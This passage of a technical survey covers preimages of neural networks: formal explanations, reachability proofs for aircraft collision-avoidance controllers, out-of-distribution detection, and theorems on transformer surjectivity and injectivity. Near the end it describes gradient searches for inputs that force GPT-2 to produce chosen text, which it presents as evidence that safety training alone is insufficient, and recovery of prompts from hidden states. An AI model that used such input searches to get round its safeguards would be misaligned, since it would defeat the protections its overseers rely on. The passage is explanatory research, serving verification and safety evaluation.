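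The kind of linear bounds that give an under-approximation can also be used to test a group of features together. In this small box the score is exactly 1 − x1 + x2, which is 0.3 at the input. Freeing either reading can lower the score by at most 0.2, so the margin of 0.3 allows freeing one reading but not both. FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, computes such a margin against each rival class. It frees the features that use the least margin, as long as no margin is exceeded, then recomputes the bounds and repeats.

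For a convolutional digit classifier, FAME produced explanations of 122 pixels in 5.6 seconds on average, while VeriX+, a leading method based on repeated verifier calls, produced explanations of 160 pixels in 57 seconds. A final pass with an exact verifier reduced FAME's explanations to 114 pixels but increased the time to 34 seconds. FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the four networks tested, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. On the exception, a fully connected traffic-sign classifier, FAME kept 333 features and VeriX+ kept 313, but FAME was ten times faster. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses even simpler interval bounds to show that some features are unnecessary, which reduces the number of calls to an exact solver.

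### Explanations as regions

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to explaining a decision with a preimage. A space explanation is a logical formula, and every input that satisfies it is guaranteed to get the same decision, so the formula describes an under-approximation of P. To compute one, the method uses a solver to prove that the input can't receive another class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition under which the proof still holds. For (1.5, 0.8) in the example network, 0 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1 is enough for a proof, so the explanation could be half of the accepted band. This condition relates the two readings to each other, which a box can't do.

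They compared this with two other kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features and has 50 hidden neurons.

| Explanation | Solver calls | Features no longer fixed | Inequalities and equalities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 13 | 38% | 8.1 | 0.08 |
| Ranges for single features | 40.4 | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 1 | 100% | 51.0 | 0.04 |

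For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, a space explanation took about 10 seconds. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the images, this time stayed fairly stable, but the time for VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, rose steeply because VeriX makes one call per pixel. Adding layers, however, made the space explanation's single call much slower.

A preimage of the whole domain is worth computing when a network has few features and many inputs need explaining. Suppose Q consists of 131 polytopes, the average number in an exact preimage in the collision-avoidance experiments. With three features, finding a minimal reason takes at most 3 × 131 = 393 small linear programs, and the same polytopes can be reused for every later input with that decision. Image classifiers have no such preimage available, so explanations have to come from a small neighbourhood of each image.

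### Whether a person can read the result

A list of hundreds of polytopes may explain little to anyone. PREMAP needed 120 polytopes for one property of the lander, each defined by inequalities in eight variables. Labbaf and colleagues report that their unreduced explanations are "too complicated to read", and one of their settings produced more than 67,000 inequalities for a digit.

A reader who asks about one input doesn't need the whole list of polytopes, however. One box, one reversal or one short set of features is enough. Björklund and colleagues' maps similarly reduce each list to a single colour per position. Labbaf and colleagues shortened one set of heart-attack explanations from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average by removing every inequality that the guarantee didn't need. This took 17 seconds per explanation, but the same reduction ran out of time on digits.

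They also looked at slices that vary two features and hold the others fixed. In one slice, the network associates high risk with greater age combined with lower blood pressure. The slice is easy to read, but it describes the network and may be wrong about patients.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* gives readability as one reason to use boxes, since unions of half-spaces are often harder to interpret. Which form is easier to read depends on the region, though. In the example, "the readings differ by at most 1" describes the whole band, which no finite list of boxes can fill.

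Repeated verifier calls don't avoid the problem either. An explanation with 457 of 784 pixels covers more than half of the image. De Palma and colleagues call one of the standard explanations too large to be meaningful. These studies judge explanations mainly by counting pixels or inequalities, which is at best a rough guide to what a person would understand.

### Sufficient for impossible inputs

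A sufficient reason has to hold for every input in the domain, including inputs that can never occur. Suppose the two sensor readings can't differ by more than 0.9. The example network then accepts every input that can occur, so no reading needs to be fixed to guarantee acceptance at (1, 0.2). The test over the whole box still returns x1 = 1, because the network rejects some impossible inputs, such as (2, 0.2).

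FAME and De Palma and colleagues' method both restrict changes to a distance ε. This excludes the most distant inputs, but it makes the explanation depend on ε. At (1.5, 0.8), the explanation must include both readings if inputs can vary over the whole box, only one if ε = 0.2, and neither if ε = 0.1. Even a small ε can also allow impossible inputs.

We can add what we know about the inputs to a preimage as inequalities. Adding −0.9 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 0.9 to every polytope of Q leaves them all empty, which is the right answer for these sensors. This works for physical limits and arithmetic relations between features, but nobody has a short list of inequalities that separates possible photographs from impossible ones.

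Unnatural inputs also matter when someone may try to fool the network. Björklund and colleagues motivate their patches with photographs of traffic signs that have graffiti or a sunbeam on them. An explanation that covered only ordinary signs would leave out the cases they want to guard against.

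## Following a controller's decisions over time

Each decision a controller makes changes the state of the system, and the controller then decides again from the new state. Whether its policy (the rule that assigns a decision to every state) ends in a collision depends on the whole sequence of decisions, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. Julian and Kochenderfer found an example in networks that issue advisories to pilots to climb or descend. When the other aircraft is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot who reacts up to three seconds late may still be climbing because of an earlier advisory, and passes above the other aircraft. The network may then advise a climb, and it can keep reversing until the aircraft nearly collide, even though each advisory suits their positions at that moment. A rule that blocked a second reversal removed these near collisions.

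To follow a policy over time, we also need a model of the dynamics. Matoba and Fleuret write Ψ(a, S) for the set of all states that can follow from a set S under action a. One state can have many successors, because a pilot may respond more or less strongly and the other aircraft may turn.

### Two ways to compute the reachable states

Both collision-avoidance algorithms start from a set R_0 of states in which an encounter can begin. They then compute R_1, R_2 and so on, the sets of states the system can reach after each step. If one of these sets contains an unsafe state, the proof fails. If the set stops changing before that happens, the policy is safe for all time.

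| Stage | Julian and Kochenderfer's grid | Matoba and Fleuret's preimages |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Divide the states into cells. For each cell, use a verifier to list every advisory the network can give there. | For each advisory i, compute its exact preimage Ξ_i. |
| One time step | For each reachable cell and each advisory on its list, bound the next states and mark every cell they touch. | For each advisory, intersect Ξ_i with the reachable states and apply the dynamics: R_t is the union of all Ψ(i, Ξ_i ∩ R_{t−1}). |
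| Form of the reachable set | A list of whole cells | A union of regions of any size |

Suppose the example network controls its own first input. Accepting adds 0.5 to x1, rejecting subtracts 0.5, x2 never changes, and any state with x1 above 2 is unsafe. The system starts in the box [1.8,1.9]×[0.5,0.6]. In this box x1 and x2 differ by at least 1.2, so the whole box lies in the preimage of "reject", and x1 drops to between 1.3 and 1.4. The two inputs then differ by at most 0.9, so the network accepts and the system returns to the starting box. It alternates between these two boxes forever, so x1 never exceeds 2.

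A grid with cells 0.5 wide gives a false alarm. The starting box lies in the cell [1.5,2]×[0.5,1], where the network accepts some states and rejects others. The grid algorithm therefore applies both actions to the whole cell. Accepting moves the cell to [2,2.5]×[0.5,1], which is unsafe.

The reachable set in this example never stops changing, because it alternates between two boxes. Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for such cycles, although the sets in their own experiments all settled.

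### How grid errors arise and grow

The finer the grid, the smaller the share of its cells that straddle a decision boundary. Matoba and Fleuret compared only the decisions at each cell's corners, so their figures for this share, including the two given earlier, are lower bounds.

| Cells per side | Total cells | Share that straddle a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64,000 | 5.1% |
| 80 | 512,000 | 2.5% |
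| 120 | 1.7 million | 1.7% |
| 160 | 4.1 million | 1.3% |
| 200 | 8 million | 1.0% |

The share is close to 2 divided by the number of cells per side. We would expect this because the boundary is a surface, so the number of cells it crosses grows with the square of the number of cells per side, while the total grows with the cube. Reducing the share to 0.1% would take about 2,000 cells per side, or 8 billion cells in total.

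Wrongly included states lead to more wrongly included states at the next step, and Matoba and Fleuret expect around 40 steps. If every step enlarged the reachable set by 1.0%, the set would be about 1.5 times too large after 40 steps. At 5.1% per step, it would be 7.4 times too large. The real growth depends on the dynamics and can be slower, because some of the added states are reachable anyway and a good policy steers states away from danger. It can also be faster, because straddling cells are not the only source of error. The algorithm also marks every cell that the next states touch, including the parts they don't reach, even where the network gives a single advisory.

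Julian and Kochenderfer limited these errors by using smaller cells where the aircraft are close together. They tested one system that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn.

| | Climb or descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |

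Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe for all time, but only for restricted dynamics. The proof for the vertical system assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot's acceleration differs from its expected value by at most 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed with a limit of 6. The proof for the turning system allowed almost no such deviation until they retrained the networks to give warnings more often. They also couldn't prove the turning system safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. These failures don't show that a collision can happen, because the states that caused them may be artifacts of the grid.

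### How exact is the preimage algorithm?

Matoba and Fleuret call their algorithm exact because it never counts a state as reachable when it isn't. Exact preimages remove the errors caused by straddling cells, but the claim also requires an exact Ψ. When aircraft turn, their next positions depend on sines and cosines of the angle between them, so a region with flat sides becomes one with curved sides. Julian and Kochenderfer enclosed such regions in boxes, and a program that stores polytopes would need a similar approximation. Even an exact Ψ only describes a model, and neither algorithm's proof applies if a real pilot accelerates less than in the model.

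The number of pieces can also grow at every step. Suppose the preimages of all the advisories contain 100 polytopes in total. Intersecting one reachable polytope with them can produce 100 pieces, and the next step can produce 10,000. Many intersections will be empty, but the number of pieces has no fixed limit, whereas a grid limits it to the number of cells. It also becomes harder to tell whether the reachable set has stopped changing, because the same region can be cut into polytopes in many ways.

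Matoba and Fleuret assume that computing the preimages takes most of the time and that the later steps are fast. They used preimages to draw a map of advisories but do not report running the full algorithm. The grid took less than six processor hours for each turning network, which has 125 neurons. Their exact method needed 53 minutes for a network with only 20 neurons, so the grid was the practical choice for the 125-neuron networks.

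Over-approximations of the preimages could make the algorithm faster. Replacing every Ξ_i with a larger set that contains it may cause the algorithm to count some unreachable states as reachable, but it can't miss any reachable ones, so a proof of safety remains valid.

### Working backward from a target or an unsafe set

We can also work backward from a set U to find the states that lead to it. Let F be the function that gives the next state when the network chooses the action. The preimage F⁻¹(U) is the set of states that enter U after one step, and the preimage of F⁻¹(U) is the set of states that enter U after two steps.

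*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses "backprojection set" for the states from which the network's own choices lead to a given set of states U. It uses "backward reachable set" for the states from which at least one available action leads to U, whatever the network would choose. Many later papers use "backward reachable set" for what the 2021 paper calls the backprojection set.

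In the example, a state becomes unsafe in one step exactly when the network accepts it and x1 is above 1.5. These states form a region with corners (1.5,0.5), (2,1), (2,2) and (1.5,2), with an area of 0.625, or about 16% of the box. Rejected states remain safe for that step because x1 decreases. Going back one more step adds the states with x1 between 1 and 1.5 and x2 ≥ x1 − 0.5, which the network accepts twice in a row. These added states also have an area of 0.625.

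When the exact region is too hard to compute, the kind of approximation we need depends on the purpose. The box [1.5,2]×[0.5,2] contains the whole one-step region, so every state outside it is guaranteed to stay safe for one step. The smaller box [1.5,2]×[1,2] lies inside the region and can't give this guarantee, because it leaves out (1.7,0.8), which the network accepts and moves to x1 = 2.2.

If the goal is instead to reach x1 above 2, the smaller box is the useful one, because every state in it with x1 above 1.5 is certain to get there. The larger box includes (1.9,0.6), which the network rejects and moves away from the goal. Guaranteeing arrival in a set therefore requires an under-approximation of the states that lead to it, while avoiding the set requires an over-approximation.

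If a disturbance can also shift x1 by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, accepted states with x1 above 1.4 may end up above 2, and they cover an area of 0.78. Only those with x1 above 1.6 must end up there, and they cover 0.48. These are the "may" and "must" states of *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*.

Backward analysis can succeed where forward analysis fails. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side. Forward analysis with a single convex set can't prove that the vehicle is safe, because any convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them. Backward analysis can, because the vehicle starts outside the set of states that lead to the obstacle. Forward analysis could also succeed if we divided the starting states into those that pass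 on the left and those that pass on the right. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) extends the backward method to nonlinear dynamics, and *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) adds a way of dividing the problem into parts.

### INVPROP's control experiments

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP, their algorithm for over-approximating preimages, on a standard control problem called the double integrator. The state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and a network chooses the acceleration a. At each step, p becomes p + v + 0.5a and v becomes v + a. The unsafe set contains positions from 4.5 to 5 with velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, and the task is to enclose the states that enter it after one to ten steps.

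One small network, with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, combined the controller and the dynamics. Chaining ten copies gave a network with 21 layers, and INVPROP enclosed each preimage with 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles. The result was compared with that of ReBreach-LP, which comes from the same line of work as the 2022 papers above.

| Method | Input splits | Volume relative to the true preimage | Seconds |
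|---|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP | yes | 4,021 | 42.9 |
| INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 17.9 |

This is the source of the claim that INVPROP's bounds are "over 2500× tighter". The volumes are estimates from a million random samples, and the ratio applies to a system with two state variables, linear dynamics and a tiny network. The ratio also depends on the number of steps, because ReBreach-LP's bounds get looser with each step back. An error that multiplies the volume by 2.3 per step multiplies it by about 4,000 over ten steps.

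The enclosures also differ in shape. According to Albool and Shoukry, the earlier method keeps one box per time step, which fits a long, slanted region badly, whereas INVPROP's half-planes can follow the slant. The experiment doesn't measure this advantage separately from that of INVPROP's tighter neuron ranges.

A second experiment is fairer in this respect because both methods computed boxes. It used a linearized model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables. INVPROP's box was at least 257 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's, even though ReBreach-LP divided the problem into 15,625 parts. INVPROP took 214 seconds, compared with 662 for ReBreach-LP.

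Neither experiment includes DRIP, a stronger successor to ReBreach-LP. Kotha and colleagues left it out because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, though they say INVPROP did better in preliminary tests.

### Combining forward and backward analysis

DRIP first computes a set that contains all the states leading to the target. It then repeats the computation with this set as the input domain, which is smaller and so gives tighter bounds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, published in 2026, extends this idea to nonlinear dynamics. In its experiments, the refinement stops when the set's volume shrinks by less than about 1% or after ten rounds.

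FABRIC also divides the time between the two directions. For a cart that has to stay in a safe region for 20 steps, it works 15 steps forward from the starting states and 5 steps back from the unsafe ones. The cart is safe if two conditions hold:

- None of the forward sets touches the unsafe set.
- The last forward set contains no state that may become unsafe within the remaining 5 steps.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, we must instead show that the last forward set lies inside the set of states that are certain to reach it. In the example network, one step forward from the starting box gives [1.3,1.4]×[0.5,0.6]. No state there has x1 above 1.5, so none can become unsafe at the next step. This proves that two steps are safe.

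FABRIC uses fewer backward steps than forward ones because backward steps take more computation. The paper reports that combining forward and backward analysis improves on forward analysis alone in tests on the cart, a car and an aircraft with six state variables.

Two other papers from 2026 replace the physical system with a simpler model. Albool and Shoukry computed backward sets for a linearized model of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, together with its controller. As with their imitation of TinyBERT, the guarantees apply only to the model. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a recurrent network with 4 memory units to model two carts connected by springs, and another with 8 units to model their controller. It computes forward sets for several steps that are exact for the two networks but not for real carts.

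### Safety for unlimited time

A proof for 10 or 20 steps does not cover what happens afterwards. One solution is to check a stronger property of each decision, so that a proof for one step also covers all later ones. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) called an advisory "safeable" if it is safe now or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They used the verifier Reluplex to look for states where a network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (about 9.4%) produced a counterexample. Some of these may be false alarms, because the linear inequalities used to approximate the unsafe regions slightly enlarge them.

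*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this approach further. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. A separate proof shows that any controller that follows the envelope keeps the system within an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves. (The two small boxes between which the example network alternates form an invariant.) The last step is to verify that the network's action is permitted in every state of the invariant. If it is, the next state is also in the invariant, and so is every state after it, so the system is safe forever.

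The permitted actions usually depend on polynomial conditions, because distances under acceleration involve squares, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. An algorithm called Mosaic therefore bounds the polynomial conditions above and below with linear ones, divides the inputs into regions and runs an ordinary verifier on each. A counterexample may be a false alarm caused by the linear approximation, so Mosaic checks the original polynomial conditions on the surrounding polytope, where the network is linear.

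Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied this to vertical collision-avoidance networks with 270 neurons each. There is a separate network for each previous advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
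| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the network outputs an instruction to climb and then one to descend steeply, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The exact check was necessary for "do not climb", where the linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

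The two "safe" results assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search with climbing and descending aircraft found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

The six "unsafe" results don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for level flight, which covers smaller networks and narrower limits on acceleration. Their grid algorithm also follows only the states that an encounter can reach under the network's advice, whereas Mosaic requires a permitted action in every state of the invariant, including states that the advice might never lead to.

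Mosaic's counterexample regions resemble a preimage because together they cover every state in the invariant where the network takes a forbidden action. But Mosaic uses the invariant to limit the search from the start, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue that a purely backward computation would lose this advantage. The approach also requires a control envelope already proved safe.

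## Finding inputs that give the decision but resemble no real data

The preimage of a classifier's decision contains every input that gives that decision, including inputs that nobody would recognize as real data. A controller comes with a model of its system, which helps to show which states can occur, but most classifiers have no such model.

Suppose the example network's two sensors have only ever given readings between 0.8 and 1.2. These readings fill a square of area 0.16 inside the accepted band, which has area 3, so about 95% of the band lies outside the data. That 95% includes (0,0) and (2,2), where both sensors may have failed in the same way. The network gives both inputs a score of 1, the highest it can produce, so a high score doesn't show that an input resembles the data.

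### Comparing the preimage with the data

To search for inputs that give the decision but resemble no real data, we describe the region the data occupy as a set D and look for parts of the preimage outside it. If D is a polytope, a linear program can find how far each piece of the preimage extends beyond each face of D. Any input outside D that lies in an under-approximation of the preimage is an example. If an over-approximation of the preimage lies inside D, no such inputs exist.

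Choosing D is the hard part. A box around all the data also contains the gaps between clusters, while a union of small balls around the data points depends on the radius we choose. Engineers can instead train the network to recognize unfamiliar inputs and use a preimage to check what it has learned.

Kotha and colleagues tested this on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Their data were points in the plane, in two separate clusters with one class each. They added a third class for outliers by drawing random points and discarding any that fell too close to the data. The network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and three scores: y0 and y1 for the clusters and y2 for outliers. It treats an input as familiar when

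max(y0, y1) ≥ y2

This output set is a union of two polyhedra, but INVPROP, their algorithm for over-approximating preimages, accepts only a single list of linear inequalities. They therefore moved the maximum into the network as an extra ReLU layer, rewriting it in the same way as max-pooling. The layer must also pass y1 through unchanged, so it computes ReLU(y1 − M) + M, where M is a lower bound on y1.

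They enclosed the preimage with 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles, first on the whole domain and then on each of its four quadrants. For comparison, they computed the half-planes exactly with an integer program.

| Method | Parts of the domain | Volume relative to the true preimage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | 4 | 1.14 | 12.0 |

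Because the preimage isn't convex, even a bound made from exact half-planes has 1.47 times the preimage's area. Splitting the domain into quadrants removed most of this excess, and the network provably classifies every input outside the resulting bound as an outlier.

However, the ratio of 1.14 compares the bound with the network's own region, not with the data. Kotha and colleagues plotted the bound and the training clusters separately and didn't measure how far the familiar region extends beyond the clusters. Their inequality also implies a threshold of 50% for the network's probability that an input is familiar, but an appendix sets the threshold at 90%, which would give a smaller preimage.

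Björklund and colleagues repeated the experiment with the improved PREMAP. On an ordinary processor, they computed an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds and an under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9 in 6.9 seconds. They call the inputs in the under-approximation "certified non-outliers", but the certificate proves only that the network classifies them as non-outliers. Any of these inputs that lies far from both clusters is a proven mistake by the detector, so the under-approximation is the right place to look for strange inputs.

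Random points cover a square well, but images made of random pixel values nearly always look like noise. A detector trained on such noise may still accept other kinds of unfamiliar images.

### How a layer discards information

Strange inputs can share an output with ordinary ones because layers discard information. Behrmann and colleagues give a test for how much information a single ReLU layer, y = ReLU(Ax + b) with n inputs, discards at a given output.

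1. If the positive outputs fix n independent linear equations on x, the preimage is a single point.
2. Otherwise, there are directions in which x can move without changing any positive output. The whole output then stays the same until a neuron that was off turns on.
3. If moving far enough in any of these directions always turns on some neuron, the preimage is bounded. If at least one direction never does, it is unbounded.

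With k independent free directions, a bounded preimage requires at least k + 1 neurons that are off. (The preimage can also shrink to a point if the boundaries of enough such neurons happen to meet there, but Behrmann and colleagues consider this very unlikely in practice.)

For example, a layer could have two inputs, x1 and x2, and the neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1) and h3 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

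| Neurons in the layer | Output | Inputs that produce it | Preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | single point |
| h1, h2, h3 | (0.5, 0, 0) | x1 = 1.5, x2 from −0.5 to 1 | bounded |
| h1, h2, h3 | (0, 0, 0) | triangle with corners (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | bounded |
| h1, h2 | (0.5, 0) | x1 = 1.5, any x2 ≤ 1 | unbounded |

In the second row, raising x2 eventually turns on h2, and lowering it turns on h3. Without h3, nothing limits how far x2 can fall.

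Behrmann and colleagues applied the test to a digit classifier that takes 784-pixel images and has 3,500 neurons in its first layer. Images with at least 784 positive outputs could be assumed to have a single-point preimage. With between 723 and 784 positive outputs, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded, and below 723 all were unbounded. In early experiments, the bounded preimages allowed only imperceptible changes to the image, because the equations determined nearly all of it.

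A preimage restricted to valid pixel values is always bounded, but it can still be very large. Within a linear region, fixing all ten scores constrains at most 10 of the 784 dimensions of an image, so the image can change in at least 774 independent directions without changing any score. Fixing only the decision allows even more freedom, since it requires only that one score be the highest.

Some activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, so they lose no information. Behrmann and colleagues point out that large changes to the input may still produce only tiny changes in the output. If a decision covers a range of scores, those tiny changes may not alter it, so the effect is much the same as replacing the negative numbers with zero.

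### Different images with the same activations

Most research on adversarial examples studies small changes to an image that alter the network's decision but not the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite error, in which the correct answer changes but the network's decision doesn't. They could change the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or photograph without changing the network's hidden activations.

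Researchers have identified cross-entropy, the standard training loss, as one cause. This loss penalizes a low probability for the correct class. If a few features are enough to make that probability high, training does little to make the network respond to the others.

Training a network to keep its decision under small input changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to ignore all changes up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to these errors than ordinary classifiers.

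The same problem can affect a robustness proof, which shows that a region around an input lies inside the preimage of one decision. This is good only if that decision is correct throughout the region. The example network accepts all of [0.5,1.5]×[0.5,1.5]. If readings that differ by more than 0.6 should count as a disagreement, the proof for this square also covers inputs that the network wrongly accepts, such as (0.5,1.5).

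### Does every output have an input?

Preimage methods can't yet handle large language models, but two recent theorems describe general properties of these models' preimages. One concerns surjectivity. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. The example network is not surjective, because no input gives a score above 1.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, examined which common layers are surjective for all weights except a set of zero volume. Two-layer ReLU networks are not. In the example network, both ReLUs have negative weights in the score, so the score can't exceed its constant term, and the same can happen in larger networks. Attention layers on their own also fail. But most modern transformers normalize the input before each layer and then add the original input to the layer's result:

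g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN is layer normalization, which keeps the size of its output within a fixed limit, so for any continuous f the added term can't exceed some size M. If x were a single number, g would be at most y at x = y − M and at least y at x = y + M, so it would equal y somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to lists of numbers. A chain of surjective layers is also surjective, so for every possible output of such a transformer, some input produces it.

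An empty over-approximation, which would prove that an output never occurs, is therefore impossible for these networks if the input can be any list of numbers, as the theorem allows. It may still be possible on a restricted domain, and text is a very restricted one. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a fixed list of numbers called its embedding, so a prompt can use only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary.

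Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this limit. They also prove that surjectivity fails when a transformer's output vector becomes its next input. Each layer can change a vector only by a bounded amount, so the second output lies within a fixed distance of the first. Language models normally feed back the embedding of a chosen token instead, so this result doesn't rule out any particular text.

To test the theorem, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that make GPT-2, an early language model, produce 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025 and 25 strings of random words. They used gradient descent to adjust the input vectors one position at a time and succeeded in all 45 cases, at about ten seconds per token. The vectors didn't have to match any token, so the inputs need not correspond to any text. Jiang and Haghtalab see surjectivity as further evidence that safety training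 is not enough defence on its own.

### Different prompts, different states

The other theorem concerns a language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the function from prompts to this state is injective, which means that different prompts always give different states. The theorem holds with probability 1 over the random initial weights and assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

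For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same state also has zero volume. They also show that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into this set.

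Tests on six models compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state. A further test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no match.

However, the theorem assumes exact real numbers. At 16-bit precision, the 768-number state of GPT-2's smallest version can take at most 2^12,288 values. There are about 2^15,992 prompts of the model's maximum length, 1,024 tokens, so some must share a state. The tests show only that such pairs are too rare to turn up by chance.

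The two theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of inputs. Every hidden state comes from some list of input vectors, but only finitely many come from prompts. Similarly, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible only when the inputs are restricted, and warns that an arbitrary input constructed to match a model's output may not resemble the original input at all.

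The map from prompts to decisions is also not injective, even if each prompt has its own hidden state. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely next token, these prompts lead to at most 50,257 decisions. The preimage of each decision therefore contains at least 10^89 prompts on average, nearly all of them meaningless strings.

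### From existence to search

Neither theorem shows how many prompts lead to a decision, what they look like or how to find them. Jiang and Haghtalab note that finding an input for a given output may be intractable in the worst case, and that their gradient search isn't guaranteed to succeed. A model scores token i by taking the dot product of its hidden state and a vector h_i, and their argument that some input produces token i as the next token applies only if h_i · h_i is larger than h_i · h_j for every other token j.

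Nikolaou and colleagues provide a search algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can try candidates for the first token until the state matches, then move on to the second. In a test on GPT-2, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds on average. But SIPIT needs the state at every position, and finding an efficient method that uses only the last state remains an open problem. SIPIT also returns only the prompt that produced those states, whereas the preimage of a decision contains every prompt that leads to it.

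### Probability instead of volume

Volume is not a useful measure for text. Prompts are isolated points in the embedding space, so any set of them has zero volume, and a coverage ratio would be zero divided by zero. A polytope in this space can be large and contain no prompts. Counting prompts is possible in principle, but each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the vocabulary size, so the longest meaningless strings would make up most of the count.

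A more useful quantity is the probability of an output under a stated distribution of prompts. If the output is rare, ordinary sampling may never produce it. Importance sampling draws more often from inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. In the example network, a random input from the box has a 0.25% chance of scoring below −0.9, so 1,000 inputs produce about two or three such scores. All inputs that score this low lie in two corner squares that make up 0.5% of the box. If we sample only from these squares, half of the inputs score below −0.9. Multiplying that half by the squares' share of the box gives the estimate, 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%.

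*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several methods on eight distributions of prompts, including English and Spanish text. On two small models, importance sampling had average losses of 2.2 to 3.3 (lower is better), while methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers had average losses of 3.8 to 6.1. A baseline that always gives the same estimate had losses of 6.5 and 6.9.

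Importance sampling depends on finding the right inputs. Missing one of the two corner squares would halve the estimate, and missing both would make it zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs, when the search finds no prompt that triggers them. Extrapolation can instead overestimate, because a model's activations contain more extreme values than the method assumes.

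The 2026 paper also describes how to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. In the example network, a quarter of all inputs score below 0, a quarter of those score below −0.5, and 4% of those score below −0.9. Multiplying the three shares again gives 0.25%, and each share is much easier to estimate than the final probability. To compare methods, the paper proposes a loss designed for probabilities of very different sizes. Under plain absolute error, an estimate of zero would look almost perfect for a one-in-a-million output.

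Such an estimate can show whether a rare output matters in practice, although it is not a proof and applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts. An output with a one-in-a-billion probability per prompt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion independent prompts.
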